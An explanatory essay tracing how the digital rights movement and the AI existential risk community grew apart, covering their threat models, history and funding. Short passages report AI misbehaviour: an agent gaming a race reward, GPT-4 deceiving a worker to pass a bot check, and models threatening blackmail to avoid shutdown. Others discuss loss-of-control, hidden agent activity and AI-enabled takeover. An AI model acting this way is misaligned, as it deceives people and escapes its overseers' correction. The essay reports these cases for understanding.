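# Why the digital rights movement and the AI existential risk community developed separately

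## The two communities and the dangers each set out to prevent

The digital rights movement and the AI existential risk community both consist of organisations, researchers and campaigners who try to protect people from harm done through computing technology. Digital rights groups defend privacy, free expression and open technology against states and companies. The AI existential risk community tries to reduce the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Members of both shared some online circles in the 1990s, but the two communities then built their own institutions and mostly worked apart. By 2026 both were pressing lawmakers about the same AI companies.

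### Who belongs to each community

The best-known digital rights group is the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that brings lawsuits, lobbies legislators and makes privacy software. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) does research, litigation and advocacy in Washington. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) covers far more than technology, but its technology staff work on many of the same issues. Access Now campaigns internationally, and European Digital Rights (EDRi) links groups across Europe. EFF and its allies worked on phones, encryption and the web long before AI, and that earlier work still influences how they approach AI. EFF, for example, describes AI technologies as "general-purpose tools" and wants any regulation to focus on who uses which products, and how.

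The AI existential risk community starts from the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit more than twenty years old, aims to help prevent superintelligence from causing human extinction. It describes itself as the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco group that produced *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, does safety research, trains new researchers and argues for safety standards. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. 80,000 Hours advises people on their careers, and its *How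 to use your career to reduce risks from AI* warns of advanced systems that accumulate power before anyone has built adequate controls. Much of the community's money and staff comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good.

AI ethics researchers and advocates form a third group, which deals with the harms of AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the quarrel between AI ethics and alignment researchers, traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Digital rights groups, by contrast, grew out of civil liberties law and computer security.

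Digital rights groups and AI ethics researchers overlap most on surveillance, but their concerns about it are not identical. Making police face recognition equally accurate for people of every skin colour would answer a well-known complaint from AI ethics research. It would not answer the digital rights objection, which many AI ethics researchers share, that police could use the system to follow anyone. The remedies can also differ. EFF's answer to biased models is to keep the market open enough for newcomers to build better ones, an idea that comes from the open-technology tradition and draws little on fairness research.

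### The two threat models

A threat model describes who or what may cause harm, how, and to whom, and what defence follows. The term is common in computer security, and people in both communities use it. EFF's *Threat model*, a glossary entry for the general public, explains that people need one because nobody can guard against every trick and every adversary, so they have to choose which threats to take seriously. EFF's *Your Security Plan* breaks that choice into six questions, which the two communities answer very differently: what to protect, from whom, how bad failure would be, how likely the threat is, how much trouble to take over it, and who one's allies are.

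| | Digital rights | AI existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A state, a company or another person with power over data and devices | An AI system that escapes human control; for some researchers, also people who use AI to seize power |
| Victim | Particular people, often dissidents, migrants or minorities, and the public under surveillance | Everyone alive, and the generations that might have followed |
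| Evidence | Contracts, official records, court files, leaks | Arguments about goals and incentives, experiments on models, forecasts |
| Time scale | Now, and repeatedly | The coming years or decades, possibly once |
| Preferred remedy | Privacy law, warrants, lawsuits, transparency, encryption | Alignment research, testing and safety standards, or a halt to development |

EFF's guide names only people and organisations as adversaries: an employer, the police, a former partner, a business rival, a government, a hacker. They may use software as a weapon or attack it. In the AI existential risk community's central model, the AI system itself is the adversary, and harm can occur without anyone intending it.

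Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) explains how people could lose control of an AI system. Developers specify a goal badly, and the system pursues it as specified. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting points in a computer race went round in circles collecting them and never tried to win. A system that can plan well would also work out that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal, and that control over its surroundings helps with almost any goal. If such a system is much more capable than the people trying to correct it, they may fail. Brookings accepted this reasoning but called the danger remote, based on an estimate of AI's abilities that later systems have exceeded.

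Digital rights groups build their case from documents. In June 2023, after a records request by EPIC, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released a partly declassified report by its own advisers. According to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023), the advisers found that the agencies were acquiring more and more commercial data about people without knowing how much they were collecting or what they were doing with it. ODNI published its first report on these acquisitions in September 2026. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) called on Congress to make federal police agencies disclose their purchases too.

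AI existential risk researchers cannot file records requests about an event that has not happened, so they rely on argument, forecasts and the behaviour of existing models. Brookings cites two cases. In a test, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be a person with impaired vision so that a human worker would solve a puzzle designed to block bots. Anthropic's 2025 models sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut the system down. Each case shows one part of the feared sequence, in a setting where the consequences were limited. A litigator may reasonably consider this evidence weak, but researchers can reply that a complete demonstration would require the catastrophe to happen.

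EFF's guide leaves room for this reply. EFF tells readers to distinguish what might happen from how likely it is, and notes that many people find certain threats unacceptable at any likelihood. People who work on extinction often reason this way. The dispute is therefore more about whether an uncontrollable AI system is plausible enough to include in a threat model than about how to build one. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* identifies this question as arguably the main difference between AI ethics and alignment researchers.

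Whether a harm can recur separates the two communities' concerns better than the usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term". Those labels fit poorly because, as the essay points out, discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and failures of control may do serious damage within a decade. MIRI already writes of a "current emergency". Unlawful surveillance happens repeatedly, so a lawyer can find a victim, bring a case and win a rule that protects the next person. Extinction would leave no one to protect, which is one reason some in the AI existential risk community want restrictions in place before there is any proof of harm.

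### One case in both models

Suppose a US government agency buys phone locations, browsing histories and financial records from data brokers, which collect and resell personal information. It gives the data to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, and asks for a list of people likely to join a protest against immigration raids.

Most of the parts of a mass surveillance system exist. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool that maps millions of people's devices from purchased phone data (EFF, 2026). Several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing histories, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. *Open a credit card, and ICE learns where you live* (Toohey, 2026)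 describes how ICE can get the identifying details in a credit file without a warrant through a $125 million deal with the data company Thomson Reuters.

The harm comes from joining the records. A location file shows the address where a phone is each night, a credit file names the person who lives there, and a browsing history shows what that person reads. ODNI (2024) conceded that information people often consider not especially sensitive can raise significant privacy concerns in the aggregate. Analysts could already join files that shared a name or telephone number. According to Just Security, language models can also identify a writer from the substance and style of a text, read uncategorized reports and posts, and search for everyone who has a given trait, such as a political opinion.

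A digital rights lawyer first asks whether the agency has the legal authority to obtain people's location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location history, and in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) it extended the reasoning to much shorter periods. Agencies argue that *Carpenter* applies only when they compel a company to disclose data, so they can buy it without a warrant. Digital rights groups call this the data broker loophole.

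The lawyer would next ask whether the people on the list know they are on it and can challenge it. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent, and warns that analysts may trust the output anyway. A false match could put someone on a watchlist or send an officer to their home. The lawyer would also ask for the agency's paperwork. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reported that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, an app that the data-analysis company Palantir built for ICE. As a remedy, Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, endorses, on EPIC's behalf, two bills that would each end warrantless purchases of this kind.

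An AI existential risk researcher first asks what the agent can do besides answer the query, which other systems it can reach, and whether it is doing what the agency intended or something that only looks like it. The researcher also asks whether anyone would notice if the agent hid part of its activity, and whether the agency could shut it down. Many in the community would add that an agent like this is too weak to threaten humanity, and that the case, however ugly, falls outside their main subject. *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, written for newcomers to AI safety, treats surveillance as a serious form of misuse but argues that preventing misuse is not enough, because well-intentioned people could still accidentally cause a catastrophe with a misaligned system.

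The two communities' concerns depend on different facts. If the agency had a warrant for every record, a lawful purpose and strict oversight, most of the digital rights objection would no longer apply, but the worry about misalignment would be unchanged. If the agent were instead perfectly obedient, the worry about misalignment would disappear, but the digital rights objection would grow stronger, because an official with bad aims would have a tool that carries out every order.

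### Concentrated power, and the meaning of "separate"

The two models overlap on that obedient tool. Writing for EFF in *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree*, Quintin (2026) warned that aspiring autocrats use the surveillance industry to threaten democracy. Scott called AI surveillance "an existential threat to our democracy", whereas AI risk researchers use "existential" for threats to the human species.

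Some of those researchers have reached the same worry from a different starting point. *AI-enabled coups*, a report summary on the forum LessWrong, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI systems loyal to one leader would remove that check, and even without a coup they would make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents easier. The summary describes the threat model as very similar to that of an AI takeover, with many of the same defences, such as auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and monitoring what they do. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but counts only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration.

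The agreement has limits. The coup scenarios mostly concern future systems that surpass top human experts, while EFF and EPIC object to purchases that agencies make today. AI existential risk researchers also weigh human tyranny against rule by AI. A commenter on the LessWrong summary argued that if a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and prevented one, it might be the best available outcome. One of the report's authors replied that work against human takeover does not typically make AI takeover more likely. Digital rights lawyers have no reason to join that debate, since rule by AI is not among the threats they consider.

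Views differ within each community. MIRI (2025) focuses its policy work on ways to halt the development of superintelligence, while the Center for AI Safety expects AI to benefit the world greatly if people can develop and use it safely. Among digital rights groups, EFF worries about rules that would shut down useful AI or shield today's dominant companies from competitors, while Scott, in an essay for EPIC, discusses at length the danger of increasingly powerful AI.

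The two communities are only partly separate. They have mostly hired different people, relied on different funders, met in different places, used different arguments and joined different coalitions, but some people have worked in both, and subjects cross over more easily than staff do. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) was written mostly by researchers at Oxford, several of them specialists in AI safety or governance. It covers city-wide face recognition, automated removal of social media posts and predictive policing, all of which EFF could have taken up itself.

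## 1990 to 2014: shared mailing lists, then separate institutions

In the 1990s some of the first people to worry about superintelligence subscribed to the same e-mail lists as people fighting the US government over encryption. Both groups expected computers to change society, and many in both distrusted the state. By 2014 the two groups had separate organisations, which had very little to do with each other.

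### EFF and the cypherpunks

EFF grew out of a 1990 search by the US Secret Service for copies of a document, taken from a telephone company's computer, that described how the 911 emergency system worked. According to EFF, agents took all the electronic equipment of Steve Jackson Games, a small publisher in Texas, and found no copy of the document. Jackson missed a release date and laid off nearly half his staff. When the machines came back, he discovered that somebody had opened and deleted the private messages of customers who used the company's bulletin board. He looked for a civil liberties group to help, but none understood the technology well enough.

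Some members of an online community called the WELL did understand it. They included Mitch Kapor, who had run the software company Lotus; John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems; and John Perry Barlow, a rancher who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead. The three launched EFF in July 1990 and announced the same day that they were suing the Secret Service. They won, and the court held for the first time that e-mail deserves at least as much protection as a telephone call.

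Kapor had to persuade people that EFF was not a "hackers defense fund", a phrase he used in Steve Jackson Games' *Formation documents and mission statement for the EFF*. He said that breaking into computers should be illegal, and that EFF was concerned with the government's overreaction to it. The founders spent their first year publishing articles, speaking to hackers and business associations, and hiring lawyers, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Invention of Digital Civil Society*. Their first staff counsel, Mike Godwin, had criticised the raids as a law student. EFF also gave a grant to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, whose Washington spokesman, Marc Rotenberg, later co-founded EPIC.

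Gilmore also helped start the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who wanted to make strong encryption available to everyone. Tim May, a retired Intel physicist, and Eric Hughes, a software engineer, called the first meeting in the autumn of 1992. The group's e-mail list soon carried more than 50 messages on a typical day.

*Crypto Rebels* (Levy, 1993) traces the cypherpunks' central tool, public-key cryptography, to a problem that bothered the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie in the 1960s. A password protects a file only as long as the system's administrator refuses to hand the file over, and a court can order the administrator to release it. In 1975 Diffie and Martin Hellman solved this by giving each user two keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but unscrambling it requires the private key. If only the user holds the private key, the administrator can't give a court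 a readable copy.

May told Levy that his side would lose a public vote on cryptography, but he expected to win anyway because the software would spread whatever politicians did. Hughes expressed the same idea in the phrase "Cypherpunks write code."

Gilmore used the courts as well. He asked the National Security Agency (NSA) for 30-year-old code-breaking manuals under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued when the agency did not reply in time. A friend then found two of the manuals in libraries. The government warned Gilmore that distributing them could mean ten years in prison, so he told the press. The NSA declassified the manuals two days after a newspaper article appeared.

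EFF's second big case brought the programmers and the lawyers together. Dan Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, wanted to publish an encryption program online. US export rules put encryption on the same list as bombs and flamethrowers, and the State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence. EFF sued, and a court ruled for the first time that the First Amendment protects software code as speech. The government then changed the export rules.

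### The Extropians, and who belonged to both circles

The Extropians hoped that technology would end ageing, make machines intelligent and let people move their minds out of their bodies. *Extropy* magazine began in 1988 with a print run of 50 copies, and *The Extropian Creed* credits it with creating the network behind an e-mail list in 1991 and a first conference in 1994. The group strongly favoured free markets. McClellan's (1995) *Observer* profile, *The Tomorrow People*, called them "boundlessly optimistic" and reported that they wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

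Encryption appealed to people with this outlook because it could keep governments out of their affairs. The two groups also overlapped socially. On the eve of that first conference, Whitaker (1994), in *PARTY*, invited the cypherpunks and Extropians lists to a potluck supper at his house in Cupertino, California. He welcomed "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers", including those who had no plans to attend the conference.

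*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* is an online archive of about 256,000 messages from the original list and its successor, written over some 20 years. Its introduction names Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo among the notable members. All three were cryptography experts, and people have suggested each of them as the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. It also names Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both later founded AI risk organisations; the economist Robin Hanson; the inventor Ray Kurzweil; and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks.

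Szabo, Finney and Dai were active members of both circles. Writing for a group or speaking at its events is better evidence of this than being on its list, since a subscriber might never have read most of the messages. Szabo wrote four articles for *Extropy* and Finney two, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine. CryptoCoinsNews reports that Finney, who had worked on early versions of the encryption program PGP, discussed cryptography on the list in technical detail with Szabo and Dai. In 2001 Szabo spoke at the Extropians' fifth conference about "smart contracts", agreements that software enforces by itself. For example, the key to a car bought on credit might stop working if the buyer missed a payment.

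They did not, however, work with the future AI risk researchers on AI risk. The surviving archives show them arguing about it. In September 2000 Finney argued that an AI would be a "smart coding aid" long before it was a genius, that people would have to direct it in those early phases, and that a system which "chooses its own goals" was close to a contradiction. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, agreed that an early system could not choose its goals, but added the condition that none of the phases go by too fast.

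Finney doubted that they would. In a message quoted a few weeks later in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (Molloy, 2000), he predicted that companies would put each improvement in AI to work at once, so the public would know the state of the art. The ethical and practical problems would "become part of the public dialogue" well before any superhuman system existed. He has turned out to be right about that. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually or suddenly, which would matter for relations between the two communities. Courts, journalists and legislators have time to react if AI improves gradually and in public, but if it improves very suddenly, only work done beforehand is useful.

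### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002 Kapor, a founder of EFF, and Kurzweil, a former member of the Extropians list, bet on whether human-level AI would arrive within a generation. Kapor bet that no computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. It was the first bet on Long Bets, a project for public bets on the future. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) gave the stake as $10,000, but the bet's own page, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), lists $20,000, presumably both men's money together. If Kapor wins, the money goes to EFF.

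In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing left most of the details open. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) fills them in strictly. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours of interviews in all. Everyone may lie about their life history. The computer then has to pass in two ways:

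- It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

A machine that two judges narrowly took for a person could therefore still fail, if those judges found the real people more convincing.

Kapor's main argument, in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), was that much of what people know from their bodies, senses and feelings has never been put into words, so a computer that learned by reading would lack this knowledge and a clever judge would notice. He also pointed to the 1980s, when investors put a lot of money into "expert systems", programs meant to match specialists. Many of the companies collapsed when the programs turned out to work only in narrow areas. He added that brains might not be computers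 in any useful sense, just as they had not been telephone switchboards.

Kurzweil relied on trends. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection handles 200 operations a second. That makes 20 million billion operations a second, which he expected ordinary chips to reach before 2020. The largest supercomputers passed that level in 2013. For the software, he expected scientists to scan the brain in fine detail, copy its principles and then educate the machine by letting it read. His *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002) calls Kapor's essay a good statement of "the classic arguments" against such machines.

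Kurzweil has been closer to right than Kapor so far, although he expected progress to come from brain scans. Language models drew little on brain scans and learned mainly from text, a method Kapor thought could not work.

The bet is unsettled, and its page names no winner. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions closely, without a short time limit, and only one participant mistook GPT-4, now several generations old, for a person. The researchers suggested that short time limits might explain the passes others had reported. Newer models have since passed a five-minute version, but two hours with a determined judge is much harder. By October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance, and he told Science Friday that he saw no reason to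 change his date.

The bet shows how differently informed people in this small community regarded advanced AI in 2002. Kapor found it hard "even to imagine" a machine that could pass, much less one that would in his lifetime. Someone who thinks that has no reason to plan defences against superintelligence. Kurzweil wrote that once a machine reached human level it would "necessarily soar past it". He looked forward to this, but anyone who shared his forecast without his optimism had a serious problem to work on. Kapor was speaking for himself. EFF was his chosen charity, but it took no side and had more immediate problems by then.

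### Digital rights after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government greatly expanded its surveillance. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up Total Information Awareness, a programme to search huge collections of travel, financial, medical and other records for patterns that might point to terrorists. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, ran it. EFF, EPIC and the ACLU campaigned against it alongside conservative groups that also opposed government files on citizens. Congress cut off the programme's funds in 2003, but intelligence agencies took over parts of it.

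Much of the pattern-finding software came from AI research, but digital rights groups treated the programme as a surveillance problem and asked about warrants, error rates and who could see the files. They first encountered AI as something the state might use against people, and many of them still see it that way.

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA had been monitoring Americans' international communications without warrants. The next month Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, brought company documents to EFF's office. They described equipment in a San Francisco building that copied internet traffic and sent the copy to a room under the NSA's control. EFF had been preparing a suit against AT&T, *Hepting v. AT&T*, and Klein's documents became its main evidence. In 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, even though the government said the litigation would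 expose state secrets. In 2008 Congress gave telephone companies retroactive immunity, and the judge dismissed the suit the following year. By then EFF had sued the NSA directly.

In 2011, Congress considered two bills against online piracy, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. They would have let the government and copyright owners seek court orders cutting off foreign sites accused of piracy from payments, advertising and search results. Early versions would also have required internet providers to block the sites. Opponents argued that this would create a censorship system that governments could use for anything.

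Demand Progress, a campaign group that the young programmer Aaron Swartz had co-founded to fight an earlier bill of this kind, helped to organise the opposition. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia closed its English edition for a day, thousands of other sites joined in, and millions of people signed Google's petition. Congressional leaders shelved both bills two days later. Digital rights groups often criticised Google and other web companies over privacy, but these companies had been among their strongest allies against the bills.

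In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. The people suing could not prove that the agency had intercepted their own messages, and the government would not tell them. That June the *Guardian* published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, that required a Verizon company to give the NSA the records of all its customers' calls. The ACLU, one of those customers, sued within a week, this time with evidence that the programme covered its own calls. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the mass collection unlawful, and Congress ended it soon afterwards.

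The leak let the lawyers identify a specific victim. EFF had needed Klein's evidence for much the same reason. After 25 years of such cases, it was natural for digital rights groups to distrust claims about a technology when no documents supported them.

### From the Extropians list to *Superintelligence*

Yudkowsky met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians list, and in July 2000 they founded the first AI risk organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It became MIRI in 2013.

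Yudkowsky at first assumed that morality was an objective fact, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover it and behave well. In *Re: AI safeguards* (2000), he admitted to having been "somewhat cavalier" about the question, and said he now tried to describe everything strictly in terms of cause and effect. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his first long treatment of the subject, analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a person's and how designers' choices could make it benevolent.

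Few Extropians came to agree fully with Yudkowsky. Four veterans of the list debated AI in January 2026, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported that their views were by then far apart. Max More, a founder of *Extropy*, stressed the danger of not building advanced AI, since ageing kills everyone and AI might stop it. Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. In a sharp departure from the old list's free-market politics, he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

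The early researchers looked for flaws in designs before anyone built them. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, suggested giving superintelligent machines a built-in desire to see expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy this desire by mass-producing tiny images of smiling faces. When Hibbard protested in 2006, Yudkowsky sent his reply, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), to four mailing lists, on the singularity, transhumanism, Extropian ideas and general AI. None of these lists dealt mainly with civil liberties, whereas in 1994 Whitaker had written to Extropians and cypherpunks at once.

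Bostrom took the subject into a university. In 2002 he published a paper that defined existential risks and sorted them into types. His list included badly designed superintelligence and a repressive world government that nobody could ever remove, a danger cypherpunks would have recognised. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats on this scale, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

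Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on a shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in 2006. In 2008 they argued there over how fast AI would take off, and their posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that an AI that could improve its own design might overtake the rest of the world before anyone could respond. Hanson, who had already debated the timing of such changes with Finney in 1998, expected many firms to improve AI together and trade the results, as they had with earlier technologies. Finney had raised the same question about speed, and the answer still determined whether ordinary law would have time to work.

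In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where readers discussed how to reason well and, increasingly, AI. The Singularity Institute drew staff and donations from these readers and received larger sums from a few wealthy people, such as the investor Peter Thiel. Dai, who still hosts archives of the old lists, became a regular contributor to LessWrong and worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

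By 2013 MIRI was inviting mathematicians to workshops on formal problems. One problem concerned an AI that designs its own successor, which it should build only if it can trust the successor's reasoning. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents a consistent mathematical system of the usual kind from proving that everything it can prove is true. An AI that accepted only what it could prove therefore could not approve a successor that reasoned as it did. No powerful AI existed at the time, but work like this did not require one.

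In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the whole case in one book. He argued that high intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, and that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. He divided the possible defences into limiting what the system could do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world, and trying to shape its goals. He put more weight on shaping its goals because he thought a superintelligence might well defeat the limits. The book became a bestseller and introduced the argument to many people outside the old mailing lists.

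### How the methods chose the people

EFF's work needed lawyers, engineers who could explain technical evidence to a judge, and clients who had been harmed. Whistleblowers and journalists supplied evidence. Petitions also needed many supporters and a vote those supporters could influence. The movement therefore attracted civil liberties groups, librarians, web companies and, on the issue of government databases, conservatives. Someone who joined because of SOPA would soon have learned to read a bill and estimate how legislators would vote.

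The Singularity Institute and its allies did not represent clients or fight legislation. They mainly produced arguments, usually long and abstract, which attracted programmers, mathematicians, philosophers and economists who enjoyed that kind of thinking. Many of them first turned up as blog readers. Donors mattered more than the public did, because the work was cheap and only a few people understood it. Most of these researchers did not want new laws, so they had little to discuss with lobbyists. Hibbard did want AI regulated, and he complained that the institute and most members of its mailing list preferred to leave it unregulated.

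Each group's methods also shaped whom its members believed. Litigators got used to asking for documents, and philosophers to testing whether an argument was coherent. This is an inference from how the groups worked, and recruits surely differed in temperament before they joined. Timing probably mattered as well. The Singularity Institute was a year old when the September 2001 attacks gave EFF and its allies more work than they could handle.

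The old meeting places were also disappearing. In November 2001 the cypherpunks list lost its original host, Gilmore's server. Rodger (2001) quoted Gilmore as saying the list had "degenerated a long time ago", but credited it with recording the birth of the "cyber-rights movement".

### The few who connected them

Finney and Dai came closest to belonging to both communities. Finney had helped build PGP, the cypherpunks' favourite tool, and he took AI seriously and argued about it for years. Both men carried ideas between the communities, but neither ran a digital rights group. Kapor did have institutional standing at EFF, but he bet against the premise of AI risk.

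News occasionally passed between the two communities. In 2001 the journalist Declan McCullagh's mailing list on politics and technology, Politech, which had many readers who cared about online freedom, carried an item on the Singularity Institute's new guidelines for friendly AI. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky told McCullagh that he was taking these actions because they gave the best chance of success, not because he was confident of succeeding.

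This early contact seems to have produced nothing lasting. The major digital rights campaigns up to 2014 did not involve AI risk researchers, whose work had no obvious need for litigation. EFF and MIRI worked on opposite sides of San Francisco Bay for years without a notable joint project. Closer contact began with Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at EFF who took up AI after 2015.

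## Who paid for each side, and what the money favoured

Digital rights groups and AI risk researchers have rarely competed for the same money. EFF gets most of its income from individuals, and smaller digital rights groups rely more on foundations. AI risk research began with gifts from a few technology investors, and a handful of funders still pay for most of it. AI risk was the poorer field for years, but by 2025 it had much more to spend than digital rights.

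### Members, foundations and court awards

EFF has more than 30,000 members. Its *Annual Report 2024* shows public support of $28.1 million in the year to June 2024. Individuals gave $19.2 million of that directly, including $11.7 million left in wills. Gifts under $1,000 totalled $4.0 million, more than twice what foundations and companies gave together.

Another $6.1 million came from cy pres awards. A class action is a lawsuit on behalf of everyone a company has harmed in the same way. If some of the settlement money goes unclaimed, or each share would be too small to hand out, a judge can approve giving it to a charity whose work helps people like those in the class. A company that mishandles its customers' data may therefore end up paying for privacy advocacy. EFF received $5.7 million from a settlement with the bank Wells Fargo and $90,900 from a settlement over a data breach at the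 health insurer Anthem.

Cy pres awards are too unpredictable to budget for. In its next tax return, EFF (2026) reported revenue of $21.6 million, down from $29.4 million, and spending of $25.8 million. Income on the line that seems to include cy pres awards fell from $6.0 million to $0.7 million. EFF could afford the deficit because it still had net assets of $56.1 million. Savings of this size suit an organisation that litigates, because lawsuits can last for years. EFF's own suit against the NSA lasted from 2008 to 2022.

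Smaller groups depend more on foundations. According to its *Supporters & finances*, Bits of Freedom, a Dutch member of EDRi, received €1.07 million from foundations and €474,000 from individuals in 2025, and its donations from companies fell by about half. Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records more than €800,000 in grants to 24 projects through a programme that supports lawsuits. In the United States, Fight for the Future Education Fund, the charitable arm of a campaign group, raised $2.3 million in the year to June 2025.

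The largest American foundations in the field include Ford, MacArthur, George Soros's Open Society Foundations and Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up. EFF thanked Ford and Open Society in 2024, and thanked Ford again in its *2025 Annual Report*. Grantable, a database of tax filings, lists a $150,000 grant from MacArthur to EFF in 2023.

These foundations also work on poverty, discrimination and democracy, and they approached AI in the same way. In 2017 Omidyar Network helped start a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes a later joint programme that paid for research on discrimination and bias and for advocacy to include civil society in international rule-making. Applicants who could name people an AI system had hurt would have fitted these programmes better than those studying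 machines that did not yet exist.

### From Thiel to Open Philanthropy

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the Singularity Institute's first major donor. In 2007 he backed a $400,000 matching-gift challenge to fund research on "safe, stable self-improving systems", according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). He later held a party for eight futurist groups, including the institute and one that wanted to build settlements at sea. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* estimated that 200 people came, and Thiel offered to match up to $1,000 from each guest to each group. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000.

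Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has personally given MIRI almost exactly as much. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mainly to AI risk work. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024.

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015. The institute invited applications and chose 37 projects that summer, so computer scientists at universities could work on AI safety without joining MIRI. The sum was small for AI philanthropy. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted nine donors who had given $583.5 million since 2015 to nonprofits that built AI tools or studied their effects, including $125 million from Microsoft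 co-founder Paul Allen to his own AI institute.

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, soon overtook every other funder of AI risk work. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. By the end of 2024 it had spent about $336 million on AI safety, around 12 per cent of all its giving, according to an analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $15.9 million, nearly ten times what Thiel gave.

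Much of the early money went into training people. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the example of a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became the training programme MATS. The first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full time on AI safety and security. A young programmer worried about AI could therefore find a paid route into this work, separate from the law schools and security companies that supplied staff to digital rights groups.

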